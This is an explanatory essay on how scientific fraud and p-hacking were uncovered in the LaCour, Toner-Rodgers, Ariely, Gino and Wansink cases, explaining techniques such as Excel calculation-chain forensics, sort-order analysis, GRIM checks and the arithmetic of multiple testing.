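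Green had not seen the raw data either. He did not have ethics approval from Columbia for the study, so he analysed only the files that LaCour posted. In a statement reprinted in Retraction Watch's *10 years after the downfall of a same-sex marriage canvassing study* (2025), he said he had made a serious mistake by not verifying the original data in Qualtrics, the online tool that LaCour said he had used for the survey.

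### LaCour's response and the retraction

Broockman and colleagues sent their report to Green on 17 May, and LaCour's adviser at UCLA, Lynn Vavreck, confronted him the next day. Green described what followed in a letter to Science, which WGBH's *An author of paper about changing minds on gay marriage seeks retraction* (2015) quotes. Nobody could trace the survey data to any source files in Qualtrics. LaCour claimed that he had accidentally deleted the files, but a Qualtrics representative examined the account and found no evidence of a deletion. Vavreck then asked for the respondents' contact details to confirm that they had taken part, and LaCour refused to provide them.

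LaCour may also have tried to create the missing evidence. Unnamed sources connected to UCLA told Bartlett that after the accusations LaCour got the passwords to two other people's Qualtrics accounts and set up survey panels in both. He then posted screenshots of Qualtrics online, but none showed when, or whether, he had sent out a survey.

LaCour published a 23-page response on 29 May, which iMediaEthics quotes at length. He apologized for misrepresenting the payments to respondents and the study's funding, but stood by the findings. He had four main arguments:

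- Broockman and Kalla got a poor response rate because they had not followed his sampling method, in which respondents recruit people they know.
- They had compared his data with the wrong CCAP variable and then altered it to improve the match. With the right variable, he wrote, the two distributions differed.
- He had destroyed the raw data because UCLA's policy required it.
- An independent experiment that did not rely on surveys had reproduced his main finding.

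The first argument might explain the disappointing pilot, but not the survey firm's denial. The second is hard to believe. Broockman and colleagues had disclosed their alteration, counting missing answers as 50, and called it the usual convention. It could inflate the peak at 50, but it could not make the distributions match across the rest of the 101-point scale. If they did pick the wrong variable, it is harder to explain why that variable matched a supposedly unrelated sample to within one percentage point. On the third, Bartlett checked the policy that LaCour had linked to and found that it required him to destroy only information that could identify respondents. LaCour's claim that he destroyed the data to follow policy also contradicted his earlier story that he had deleted it by accident.

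Science had retracted the paper the day before, with Green's agreement but without LaCour's. In *Editorial retraction*, the journal's editor, Marcia McNutt (2015), gives two reasons: LaCour had misrepresented the payments to respondents and falsely stated who sponsored the study. His lawyer had confirmed both. McNutt mentioned the statistical irregularities and missing survey data only as additional concerns, and did not declare the data fabricated. The journal could act within days because LaCour's side no longer disputed the facts it relied on, whereas a finding of fabrication would have had to wait for an investigation.

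### A later experiment that found an effect

About a year after the retraction, Broockman and Kalla published their own canvassing experiment in Science. A ten-minute doorstep conversation in South Florida substantially reduced prejudice against transgender people. Broockman and Kalla have since run at least nine or ten further versions on issues including immigration. Kalla told Retraction Watch that this style of canvassing can durably reduce prejudice.

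LaCour's broad claim, that a short conversation can have a lasting effect on a voter's attitudes, was probably true, but Broockman and Kalla's experiment did not support all of his details. In his paper the effect depended on who the canvasser was, while in their experiment the canvasser's gender identity made no difference.

None of this makes his data any more credible. A replication tests a claim about the world, and a claim can be true even if the first person to publish it invented the evidence. A fabricator who wants to be believed has good reason to choose a plausible hypothesis, and some plausible hypotheses are correct. LaCour's fourth argument fails for this reason. Even if the independent experiment succeeded as he said, it could show that canvassing works, but not whether 11,948 people had answered his survey. A failed replication would not have settled that question either, because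 honest studies often fail to replicate.

The invented evidence did harm in the meantime. Dave Fleischer, who ran the canvassing programme at the Los Angeles LGBT Center, told Bartlett that his team had adapted its work to suit LaCour's study. To create control groups, canvassers talked to some households about recycling and skipped others. The canvassers did visit voters' homes, but the survey that was supposed to measure the effect seems never to have been carried out.

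### Toner-Rodgers's unnamed company

In November 2024 Toner-Rodgers, then a second-year doctoral student, posted the preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a company with more than 1,000 researchers that had given its materials scientists an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*, the preprint claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and came up with 17% more product innovations than teams without it. It also claimed that the tool made the scientists less happy in their work.

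The paper spread quickly, although no journal had accepted it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both referred to it. Futurism reported that two of MIT's leading economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, praised it, and that Acemoglu called it "fantastic". Toner-Rodgers submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the field's most prestigious journals.

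The first doubts on record came from a computer scientist with experience in materials science, who took them to Acemoglu and Autor in January 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in TechCrunch's *MIT disavows doctoral student paper on AI's productivity benefits*. The two economists alerted MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

MIT announced the result on 16 May in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the veracity of the research. It had asked the journal and arXiv, the server that hosted the preprint, to withdraw the paper. It had also told the author to ask arXiv to withdraw it himself, but he had not yet done so. He was no longer at MIT.

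MIT did not explicitly find that Toner-Rodgers had fabricated the data. It referred to mitigating "the effects of misconduct" but did not specify the misconduct, what was wrong with the data, or how the reviewers had found out. It cited student privacy law as the reason for not disclosing the review's outcome. In a joint statement, Acemoglu and Autor also concluded only that nobody should rely on the findings. An outsider can therefore be confident that the paper is worthless as evidence, but cannot learn from MIT's announcement whether the company existed, whether it supplied any data, or whether Toner-Rodgers altered that data.

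Critics of each paper faced disapproval from colleagues for criticizing it. Two days after the announcement, Stuart Buck, who had questioned the MIT preprint, wrote in a newsletter about the backlash he had faced. Kalla told Retraction Watch that he and Broockman had had similar concerns ten years earlier.

### Artifact review of confidential data

Companies often have good reasons to keep their data private, and economists would learn much less about firms if journals refused all papers based on private data. But artifact reviewers who cannot get the data can only read the code or run it on synthetic data. Running it on synthetic data doesn't show that the real data exist, so the reviewer has to take that on trust.

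A reviewer might also get permission to run the code on the real file, which is better because they can compare the output with the paper. But this only brings the review up to the standard LaCour's study met.

Confidentiality also prevents the later scrutiny that exposed LaCour. Broockman told Retraction Watch that "the hero here is open data". To find the irregularities, the three critics needed every row of LaCour's file and a second dataset that someone else had deposited. Outsiders can't check a confidential file for data anomalies (patterns that real data of that kind would be very unlikely to show). Confidentiality also removes the deterrent effect of open data, because the author never has to deposit a file.

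If the company is also anonymous, readers have nobody to ask.

### Asking a third party

The most useful check on LaCour's study was to ask other organizations whether they had done what he claimed. Asking required no statistics, and the answers were harder to explain away than an unusual correlation. The survey firm had no record of the project, and the Qualtrics representative found no trace of the deleted files. iMediaEthics reported that the Ford Foundation, the Haas Fund and the Williams Institute, which LaCour had thanked for funding, each told The New York Times that they had given him none.

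It is not clear that anyone contacted the company about Toner-Rodgers's data, and MIT did not disclose whether its reviewers had. Because he was a student, MIT could have required him to name the company and produce a data agreement, while a reader of the preprint could only have guessed which company it was. MIT's use of the word "provenance" suggests that the reviewers considered where the data came from, but not that a company told them.

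A journal could make this check routine without publishing anything confidential. The author would privately tell the editor who supplied or collected the data. The editor would then ask that organization whether it had done so, roughly how many people the data covered, and what period they came from. For most papers, this would take less time than installing the software.

The editor would have to find the company's contact details independently. LaCour had passed on an email that appeared to come from a uSamp vice-president, but uSamp had never employed this person. An editor who replied to that address might well have received a reassuring answer.

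The question must also be about the step that is in doubt. The Los Angeles LGBT Center could have truthfully confirmed that its canvassers visited voters for LaCour's study, but this would not have shown that the survey took place. Fleischer recalled LaCour showing him survey responses arriving live on a laptop, which he now assumes was a hoax. Only the firm that supposedly recruited the respondents, or the respondents themselves, could have confirmed the survey.

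Even a truthful confirmation from the right organization shows only that someone collected data, and the author may have changed the data afterwards. To detect that, an editor would need either the supplier's original copy for comparison or file forensics, which means inferring how someone edited a data file from traces the software left in it. In medicine, some editors instead screen the individual patient data of submitted trials for signs of fabrication.

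Broockman warns against designing research rules around fraud. He compares cases like LaCour's to plane crashes, which get far more attention than their number justifies, and told Retraction Watch that fraud would not be among his top five reasons why published research is less truthful than it could be. He considers p-hacking and the selective use of data bigger problems, and Kalla worries more about sloppiness. Their view is a good reason not to investigate every author heavily, but it is little reason to avoid sending a single email.

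Green has changed how he works with co-authors so that teams, rather than individuals, collect and analyse the data. The teams share and date-stamp their materials, and their replication files start from the basic inputs. An outsider who doubted one of these studies could question several people and compare their answers with dated records.

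## Spreadsheet evidence against the signing-at-the-top studies

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, that people who sign a form at the top, before filling it in, lie less than people who sign at the bottom. Outsiders have since shown that someone fabricated data in one of the paper's three studies, and have presented strong evidence that someone altered the data in another.

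In 2020 the five authors and two colleagues published six new studies, none of which reproduced the effect, and publicly posted the original data alongside them. They had noticed that the two groups of customers in the paper's field experiment with a car insurer differed by about 15,000 miles before anyone signed anything, and they suggested that the randomization might have failed. A team of researchers who remain anonymous downloaded the file and found a much bigger problem, which they published with Data Colada, a blog run by the behavioural scientists Uri Simonsohn, Leif Nelson and Joe Simmons.

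### The car-insurance study

Customers on 13,488 policies had reported the current odometer readings of up to four cars. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, so the researchers treated higher figures as more honest. They calculated the miles driven by subtracting each car's previous reading, which the insurer had on file, from the new one. Customers who signed at the top seemed to have driven about 2,400 miles more than the others, a difference of 10.3%.

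In real data, most people drive a moderate amount, while a few drive very little or a great deal. Data Colada's *Evidence of Fraud in an Influential Field Experiment About Dishonesty* (2021) shows that in this file every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common. For the first car on each policy, 115 customers had driven less than 500 miles, 126 had driven between 49,500 and 50,000, and none had driven between 50,000 and 50,500. The time between the two readings varied from customer to customer, which should have blurred any upper limit. A sharp limit would make sense only if somebody had excluded every car above 50,000 miles, and the original paper mentioned no such exclusion. An Excel formula that draws random numbers between 0 and 50,000 would produce this pattern.

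The new readings also showed no sign of rounding. People often round large numbers when they write them down. Montag (2015), in *Identifying Odometer Fraud*, studied 250,000 Czech used-car advertisements and gave rounding as one reason why standard statistical tests for fraud did not work on them. Many of the earlier readings ended in 00 or 000. In the new readings, supposedly handwritten by the same customers, those endings were no more common than any others, as would be expected if a random number generator had produced them.

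The third clue was that the file used two fonts. Half of the earlier readings for the first car (6,744) were in Calibri and half were in Cambria. The file had 22 Calibri customers with four cars, and each had a counterpart in Cambria whose four readings were all higher, by less than 1,000 miles. The same was true of the 12 Calibri customers whose first car had done more than 350,000 miles. Round numbers were common among the Calibri readings but not the Cambria ones. Data Colada concluded that someone had copied the Calibri records and added a random number of up to 1,000 to each reading, perhaps to hide the copying. A million simulations designed to make the two halves as similar as possible by chance never produced a match as close as the one in the real file.

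The two fonts in the spreadsheet were useful because they split the file into two halves that the analysts could compare. They don't prove manipulation by themselves, since people often paste numbers from one file into another. A reviewer who reran the analysis would have had no reason to look at the fonts and would have got the published difference of 2,400 miles.

### Ariely's and the insurer's accounts

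Data Colada could not tell from the file who had fabricated the data. Ariely had told them that he was the only author in touch with the insurer, so it could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the company. Excel listed Ariely as the file's creator, but it would also have done so if he had only pasted the company's data into a new workbook. Mazar also supplied an earlier version that Ariely had emailed to her in February 2011. It already had both fonts and the same mileages, so the duplication happened before she received it. The effect in this version was reversed. Ariely told her he had accidentally switched the labels while renaming the two groups, and she swapped them back.

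Ariely has denied fabricating data. In a response posted with the Data Colada article, he said that the insurer had collected, merged and anonymized the data before sending it to him. The insurer, which Data Colada's *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (2023) names as The Hartford, told NPR in 2023 that someone had changed the size and characteristics of its data without its knowledge after it supplied them. If that is right, an editor who emailed the company in 2012 to ask how many policies it had provided would have found the problem. PNAS retracted the paper in September 2021.

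Data Colada later examined another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of deadlines and procrastination, using spreadsheets that had come from his email account in 2006. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Data Colada, 2026) found that the file for one experiment reproduced all nine means and standard errors in the paper's main figure. But 18 of the 20 people in one group had made the same number of corrections on each of three proofreading tasks as someone whose ID number was exactly ten away from theirs. Only 11.7% of people's estimates of the minutes they had spent were round numbers, compared with 85% in a replication.

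In *An Update* (2026), a statement on his website, Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and wrote that he could not answer the questions about them from his records or memory. His co-author, Klaus Wertenbroch, said he had never had access to the data. Both asked the journal to retract the paper, and it did, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted after sleuths find signs of data tampering*.

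### How Excel records a moved row

The other disputed study in the 2012 paper took place in a laboratory at the University of North Carolina in July 2010. Participants had five minutes to solve 20 puzzles and earned $1 for each one they said they had solved. They then filled in a mock tax form on which they could claim the cost of travelling to the laboratory. Some signed at the top, some at the bottom, and a control group did not sign. Among those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their puzzle score, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. Those who signed at the top also claimed less in expenses, an average of $5.27 compared with $9.62. According to Data Colada, Gino was the only author involved in collecting and analysing these data.

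The posted spreadsheet listed participants by group and then by ID number, with a few exceptions. ID 49 appeared twice. Six neighbouring rows, 67 to 72, were also out of sequence: the last three in the sign-at-top group and the first three in the sign-at-bottom group. Data Colada knew of no way to sort the file into this order, so they looked for evidence that someone had moved rows by hand.

An .xlsx workbook is a zip archive, a bundle of smaller files that any unzipping program can open. Separate files hold the numbers, the text and the formatting. If the workbook has formulas, the archive also includes calcChain.xml, which lists the cells with formulas in the order Excel calculates them. At first, this is often the order in which someone entered the formulas. When someone drags a row elsewhere, Excel updates the address of its formula but can leave the formula in its old place in the list.

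In an invented example, a sheet lists seven participants in rows 2 to 8, sorted by group and ID number. Column E adds up each person's expenses. The researcher entered those formulas from top to bottom, so the chain is E2, E3, E4, E5, E6, E7, E8. Row 3 holds participant 4, who is in the control group. Someone drags that record to the end of the sheet, relabels it "sign at bottom" and closes the gap, so the rows that were below it move up by one. The chain is now E2, E8, E3, E4, E5, E6, E7.

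| Invented example: row now | Participant | Group now | Place in the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Control | 1st |
| 3 | 6 | Control | 3rd |
| 4 | 2 | Sign at top | 4th |
| 5 | 5 | Sign at top | 5th |
| 6 | 3 | Sign at bottom | 6th |
| 7 | 7 | Sign at bottom | 7th |
| 8 | 4 | Sign at bottom | 2nd |

Participant 4 now comes after participant 7, which is odd in a sorted list. In the chain, the formula for participant 4 is still between those for participants 1 and 6, both in the control group. The number 4 fits there, so the row probably used to be there.

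### Rows 67 to 72

Data Colada applied the same reasoning to the six rows in the real file:

| Row | ID | Group in the file | Neighbours in the chain | Apparent original group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67 and 72 | 51 and 52 | Top and bottom | IDs 50 and 53 | Control |
| 68 | 12 | Top | IDs 8 and 13 | Bottom |
| 69 | 101 | Top | Row 34, on one side only | Probably control |
| 70 | 7 | Bottom | IDs 3 and 10 | Control |
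| 71 | 91 | Bottom | IDs 90 and 92 | Bottom |

Row 71 apparently moved within its own group, which would not have changed the result. Data Colada admitted they could not explain this move.

The six rows had a large effect on claimed expenses. *The Gino-Colada Affair*, an online reanalysis, calculated the group averages with the rows as published, without them, and with the two sets of three exchanged:

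| Rows 67–72 | Sign at top | Sign at bottom | p-value across all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | $5.27 | $9.62 | 0.005 |
| Removed | $5.70 | $8.39 | 0.057 |
| Exchanged between top and bottom | $7.10 | $7.68 | 0.637 |

These averages imply that the three people in the sign-at-top rows claimed less than $1 on average, and the three in the sign-at-bottom rows about $22.

The last line of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chain does not suggest that rows were simply swapped between the top and bottom groups. Most of the six rows seem to have come from the control group. A rough calculation from the same averages suggests that returning each row to its apparent original group would leave a gap of just under $3 between top and bottom, so the moves would account for about a third of the published difference. The rest might be a real effect, or someone might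 have typed new numbers over old ones, which the chain doesn't record.

### What the calculation chain can and cannot show

According to Microsoft's *Excel Calculation Chain Metadata*, Excel may reorder the chain whenever someone edits or recalculates the workbook. One workbook can have several valid chains, and different editing histories can produce the same chain. The chain also contains no names or dates. It can therefore suggest that a row was moved, but it can't show who moved it, when or why.

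In *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*, Gino went further and argued that the chain was unsuited to this purpose. She showed that sorting a sheet or dragging a formula down a column can put the chain out of order without any tampering, and that copying and pasting a row leaves no trace in the chain. By her count, 67 of the 101 rows in the file had at least one formula out of order, and the suspicious rows were no worse than the rest.

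Her count shows that the chain was untidy, and Data Colada had already said they couldn't explain every odd pattern in it. But her count doesn't explain why the displaced formulas ended up where they did. Excel doesn't use participants' ID numbers when it reorders its calculations, so it would have been a strange coincidence for it to put ID 7 between 3 and 10, ID 12 between 8 and 13, and ID 91 between 90 and 92.

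Gino also offered an innocent explanation for the order of the rows. The study was on paper, and she thought that research assistants had stacked the forms by group and typed them in without sorting the file, so a few could easily have been out of place. She acknowledged that she did not know why only a few were. Her explanation could account for the ID numbers, but not for the chain. If the assistants had typed the rows in their present order, the formulas in the chain should mostly follow that order too.

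A better innocent explanation is that someone found a few forms filed under the wrong group and moved their rows to the right one, which would leave the same trace as tampering. The extreme values in the moved rows make this explanation less likely, but only the original records could rule it out.

Gino also argued that she had no motive. By her reading of the sorting rule, Data Colada should have flagged ten rows rather than eight, and the findings held without those ten. She acknowledged that without Data Colada's eight, the result for expenses was no longer significant, though the results for cheating on the puzzles still were. But dropping altered records does not remove the bias, as Data Colada pointed out about a similar recalculation in Harvard's investigation. If you change every six you roll to a one and later discard the changed rolls, the remaining rolls contain no sixes, so their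 average is still too low.

### Sort order in a 2014 study

Data Colada used a second technique on a paper by Gino and Scott Wiltermuth, which reported that people who cheated on a coin-toss task were more creative afterwards. Gino had sent them the data several years earlier as a .csv file. That format has no calculation chain, so they had to rely on the order of the rows, as *Data Falsificada (Part 3)* (Data Colada, 2023) explains.

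The file listed people who had not cheated and then people who had, with each group sorted by how many uses for a newspaper they had thought of. All 135 non-cheaters were in order, but 13 of the 43 cheaters were not. One cheater with 13 uses, for example, was listed between people with 4 and 5. If someone had sorted the file and then changed that number, it must originally have been 4 or 5.

Data Colada replaced all 13 scores in this way. The difference between cheaters and non-cheaters had been highly significant (p < .0001) but no longer was (p = .180 or .292, depending on whether they used the higher or lower possible value). The two groups' scores also became very similar across the full range. To check that this would not have happened with any 13 cheaters, they made the same reductions to 13 chosen at random, repeated this a million times, and almost never got two groups that similar.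 The method assumes that whoever changed the scores did not sort the file again afterwards.

### Harvard's comparison with earlier files

In the autumn of 2021, Data Colada sent Harvard Business School a report on four of Gino's papers. Harvard could obtain earlier versions of the data, which the bloggers did not have, and it hired a forensic firm to compare them with the published files. The findings became public through exhibits in the lawsuit Gino filed, and Data Colada's *Exhibits 3, 4, and 5* (2023) summarizes them.

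For the signing study, the firm used a file from the research assistant who had helped with the study. By ID and group, it matched 90 of the 101 published records to this file. The 11 unmatched records included all eight ID numbers that Data Colada had flagged. The firm found that 52% of the published responses contained entries that someone had changed "without apparent cause", and many of the changes favoured the hypothesis. This is much stronger evidence than the chain because the firm could compare two versions of the data without having to infer one of them.

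The comparison alone does not show who made the changes. *Metadata Falsificada* (Simonsohn, 2026) describes a report on that question by Julian Ackert, Harvard's computer forensics expert. The assistant emailed the data to Gino on a Friday afternoon, and Gino saved the file on Saturday evening. By 4:30 on Sunday afternoon, she had sent her co-authors results from a version with three extra participants and many changed values. Nine days later, the assistant happened to send the data again, still without the anomalies, which makes it unlikely that the assistant had made the changes.

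The firm found similar problems in the other three papers. It did not report on the newspaper scores in the 2014 study, so Data Colada's 13 guesses remain unconfirmed. It did find an earlier Excel file in which the difference on another creativity test was not significant. Some cells in that file were shaded grey, and the later version had different values for those observations.

The dispute over a 2020 paper about networking is the clearest test of Gino's explanations. Participants had described a networking event in their own words and rated how dirty or inauthentic it made them feel. Harvard treated the data in Gino's Qualtrics account as the original and found 168 altered rows in the published version. Gino suggested that someone with access to her account might have changed the Qualtrics data later to hurt her, or that an assistant had made honest errors while cleaning the file.

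Simmons (2024), in *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, replied by comparing participants' ratings with the words they wrote. One participant who wrote "dirty" had given the highest possible ratings in Qualtrics but had the lowest in the published file. Across the 104 rows with altered feelings ratings, the Qualtrics ratings matched what people wrote, while the published ones tended to contradict it. An intruder who altered the Qualtrics data would have had to turn nonsensical answers into sensible ones. Honest error is also a poor explanation for so many changes that helped the hypothesis.

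In an exhibit to Gino's lawsuit, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor and one of Gino's supporters, offered other explanations for the irregularities in all four studies, according to *Francesca Gino's Best Case Against The Harvard Business School* (Byrne, 2025).

### The court case and Gino's tenure

Harvard put Gino on leave and asked the journals to retract the papers. In August 2023 she sued the university and the three bloggers for $25 million. In her complaint, she stated that she "has never falsified or fabricated data", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Embattled by Data Fraud Allegations, Business School Professor Francesca Gino Files Defamation Suit Against Harvard*. A judge dismissed her defamation claims in September 2024, ruling that she was a public figure and that the Constitution protected criticism of her research, according to DV's *Harvard sviptir starfsmann æviráðningu*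 (2025). Her other claims against Harvard continued. In May 2025 Harvard revoked her tenure.

Harvard then made its own claim, alleging that Gino had fabricated another spreadsheet. In October 2023 she had announced on her website that she had found the correct dataset for the signing study and that it matched the published results. Simonsohn explains that Excel recorded the file as last saved in September 2023, while the laptop's operating system gave a date in July 2010. Saving a file updates both dates and copying it updates only the operating system's, so the operating system's date should never be earlier than Excel's. Ackert concluded that someone had backdated the file by hand. A 2021 copy of the laptop's contents had a different file with the same name in the same folder. Gino has sworn that the file is genuine and that she found it in 2023 among materials from her old office.

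On 2 November 2026 Judge Myong Joun ruled for Harvard on all eight of Gino's remaining claims, without a trial. He upheld the university's power to revoke her tenure and wrote that its earlier sanctions had "a substantial contemporaneous evidentiary basis". But he stressed that he had not decided whether she committed misconduct, according to *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial* (Chavez, 2026). The ruling is therefore evidence that Harvard acted within its rights, but it adds no evidence that the data were manipulated.

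Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her claim for breach of contract. She argued that he had applied the wrong legal standard and that three of the four papers were too old to investigate under Harvard's six-year limit. Harvard had treated them as recent enough because she had cited them within that period. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) reported in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling in Harvard Lawsuit* that the court had not entered a final judgment at the end of November. Harvard's defamation claim against her and its request for sanctions over the alleged destruction of evidence were still pending.

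### Data saved as plain text

A .csv file is plain text containing only values separated by commas, so saving a workbook in that format removes the fonts, the formulas and the calculation chain. The row order survives, as it did in the 2014 study, but sorting the file again would erase it. Many journals and archives prefer plain text because any program can open it. For a research agent, an execution log might supply the missing history of edits.

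If the insurance data had been in a .csv file, investigators could still have found the flat distribution and the missing round numbers, but they would have had no fonts to separate the originals from the copies. In the signing study, a .csv file would still have shown the out-of-sequence ID numbers, but nothing in it would have suggested where the rows had come from. File forensics can catch only people who leave traces, and anyone can learn from Data Colada's posts which traces to remove.

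## Wansink's food studies and a retracted preregistration claim

File forensics can catch someone who moves rows or types over numbers, but p-hacking leaves no such traces, because the data are real and rerunning the reported analysis gives the same p-values.

The evidence has to come from outside the published paper. Critics of Brian Wansink, a food researcher at Cornell University, eventually had his emails, and those who questioned a 2023 paper on replication in psychology had the plans its authors had filed in advance.

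### The arithmetic of repeated testing

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when this probability is 5% or less. A test of an effect that does not exist therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive and a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If a researcher runs 20 independent tests of effects that do not exist, the chance of at least one false positive is

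1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

With five tests it is 23%.

Tests on a single dataset are rarely independent. Diners who eat more pizza also tend to make more trips to the buffet, so a fluke in one measure often appears in the other. Twenty tests of nonexistent effects still produce one false positive on average, but when the tests are positively correlated, the false positives cluster and more searches produce no false positives. If every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 64% to about 42%. If the 20 tests are five different tests, each run in four nearly identical ways, the chance is about 23%, and it drops to 5% only if all 20 are effectively the same test.

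Readers can correct for a search through many tests if they know how many were run. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a researcher who ran 20 would need a p-value of 0.0025 or less. Readers who don't know about the other tests will overrate a p-value of 0.03, because the smallest of 20 independent p-values will be that low 46% of the time even if none of the effects exists. The same problem arises when a coding agent tries many specifications or keeps the model with the best test score.

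The analyses in such a search can all be reasonable. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in Nature in 2026, at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data behind each of 100 studies. The project's premise was that researchers can justify several different analyses of the same data. Someone who chooses among them after seeing the results is very likely to find something to report, even if they can defend every choice.

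### The pizza papers

In November 2016 Wansink, who ran Cornell's Food and Brand Lab, wrote a blog post praising Özge Siğirci, an unpaid visiting scholar from Turkey. *Science, we have a systemic problem* (2017) quotes the post at length. Wansink had given her the data from what he called a "failed study", in which diners at an Italian restaurant paid either $4 or $8 for an all-you-can-eat buffet. She analysed the data repeatedly until she found results that held up, and she, Wansink and their colleagues published four papers from them. Wansink presented this as an example of hard work, but many readers thought he had described p-hacking.

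The post also led three researchers to read the papers closely. In *Statistical heartburn*, van der Zee, Anaya and Brown (2017) explain that they asked for the data, and the lab's communications specialist suggested that they repeat the study instead. They therefore worked from the published numbers alone and found about 150 inconsistencies.

Many involved the number of diners. The study had recruited 139 people, of whom 133 were adults. Two papers analysed 122 of them, one analysed 105 and one analysed 95, and the papers only partly explained the differences. The 95 appeared to be the diners from the larger sample who had eaten no more than three slices of pizza. If so, no group in the smaller sample should have had more people than the same group in the larger one, but three out of four did:

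| Diners who ate | Paper with 122 diners | Paper with 95 diners |
|---|---|---|
| One slice, at $4 | 15 | 18 |
| One slice, at $8 | 22 | 19 |
| Two slices, at $4 | 6 | 18 |
| Two slices, at $8 | 12 | 21 |

The papers also contradicted each other about the meal. One claimed that pizza was by far the most popular item on the buffet, but another reported that women eating with men averaged 1.33 slices of pizza and 4.83 bowls of salad.

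Statcheck, an automated tool that recalculates p-values from the test results in a paper's text, found no errors in any of the four papers. It could not read tables, where most of the numbers were, and it does not check whether the test results themselves are correct.

### Means that whole numbers cannot produce

One check that van der Zee and colleagues used is called GRIM. It applies when each answer is a whole number, such as a rating from 1 to 9. The answers then add up to a whole number, which limits the possible averages.

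Suppose a paper reports that 28 people gave an average rating of 5.19 on a whole-number scale. Ratings that total 145 give an average of 5.18, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper must have the wrong average, the wrong number of people or a misleading description of the data. With ten people, the second decimal place must be zero, so the check can be done at a glance. One of the pizza papers reported averages of 2.25 and 3.92 for a group of ten.

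GRIM misses many errors. With 28 people, 28 of every 100 two-decimal averages are possible, so a wrong number picked at random would pass 28% of the time. The check weakens as the group grows, and with 100 people or more it can't detect any errors in averages reported to two decimal places. Van der Zee and colleagues give the example of a true average of 4.28 from 58 people. GRIM would catch the mistake if the paper reported 4.27, but not if it reported 4.26.

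The test can also raise false alarms. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, stresses that the data must be whole numbers and that the checker must know the sample size. In the example above, if one of the 28 people had skipped the question, the other 27 could have produced an average of 5.19, since 140 divided by 27 is 5.185.

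Skipped questions could not plausibly explain all 150 problems in the pizza papers, but carelessness might. Van der Zee and colleagues guessed that the lab had mixed things up while dividing one project into publishable pieces. They wrote that they could not tell whether individual inconsistencies were typing or calculation errors, and they deliberately did not examine how the lab had arrived at its hypotheses. Their checks showed that the papers' numbers were unreliable, but could not have shown p-hacking, because a researcher who runs 50 analyses and copies the best one correctly into the paper will pass every check.

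While their article was under review, the lab released the dataset with its own reanalyses. The reanalyses left many of the inconsistencies unexplained and introduced new ones. If the journals had required data and code from the start, rerunning the analyses would probably have exposed many of the errors. The authors could then have corrected them, but the corrected papers would still have come from the same search.

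### Emails about the search

Cornell looked into some of Wansink's work after the first criticisms and cleared him of misconduct. As a private university, it did not have to release his emails, so Stephanie Lee of BuzzFeed News found papers he had written with researchers at public universities and requested those researchers' correspondence under open-records laws. She describes the process in the Center for Health Journalism's *Emails showed how a famous Ivy League food lab was cooking up shoddy data*. One request, to New Mexico State University, covered eight years of emails, and she published her main story about them in February 2018.

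In 2013, before Siğirci arrived at Cornell, Wansink emailed her instructions for the pizza data. He told her to divide the diners into groups, such as men, women, people sitting alone, people who ordered alcohol and people who sat near the buffet. She was then to look for relationships between those groups and outcomes such as the number of slices, the number of trips and whether the diner had dessert. He named 11 groups and five outcomes, which makes 55 combinations, and ended both lists with "and so on". If those 55 were independent tests and none of the effects existed, the chance of at least one false positive would be 94%. The actual chance would be lower because many of the groups overlap, but he was also inviting her to add more combinations. He wrote that finding as much as possible would give her the best chance of a publication.

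Other emails described similar searches. In 2009 Collin Payne, a collaborator at New Mexico State, reported running 400 analyses of a study on eating and television "to no avail". Before submitting a paper on whether Elmo stickers encourage children to choose apples, Wansink wrote that its p-value of 0.06 should be lower and suggested some "tweeking" to "get that one value below .05".

The apple email is evidence of what Wansink wanted, but the paper appeared in 2012 with the 0.06 unchanged. The journal replaced the paper in 2017 with a version that reported 0.02. It then retracted that version too, because the children had been preschoolers, not 8 to 11 years old as the paper stated.

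A reporter can mislead readers by selecting emails, just as a researcher can by selecting results. Undark's *Brian Wansink* (2018) criticized the coverage for taking on "an almost campaign-like quality". Lee wrote that she had left out many unflattering emails because they did not clearly amount to misconduct, and had published two in full to avoid cherry-picking. The instructions to Siğirci are hard to read innocently in any context, and they match what Wansink had already written in public. They are good evidence that the lab searched for significance, but not that anyone invented the diners.

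### Cornell's finding and Wansink's defence

Cornell reopened its investigation and announced the outcome in September 2018. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Prof Brian Wansink Resigns After Academic Misconduct Investigation* (2018) quotes the provost's statement, which listed misreported data, "problematic statistical techniques", failure to document and preserve results, and inappropriate authorship. Wansink resigned, effective at the end of the academic year, and the university barred him from teaching and research.

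The day before that report, JAMA and its sister journals retracted six of Wansink's papers. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Cornell had told the editors that Wansink had not kept the original data and that the university could not vouch for the results. The journals therefore did not have to decide whether he had p-hacked. By the following month, Lee counted 15 retractions and 15 corrections of his work.

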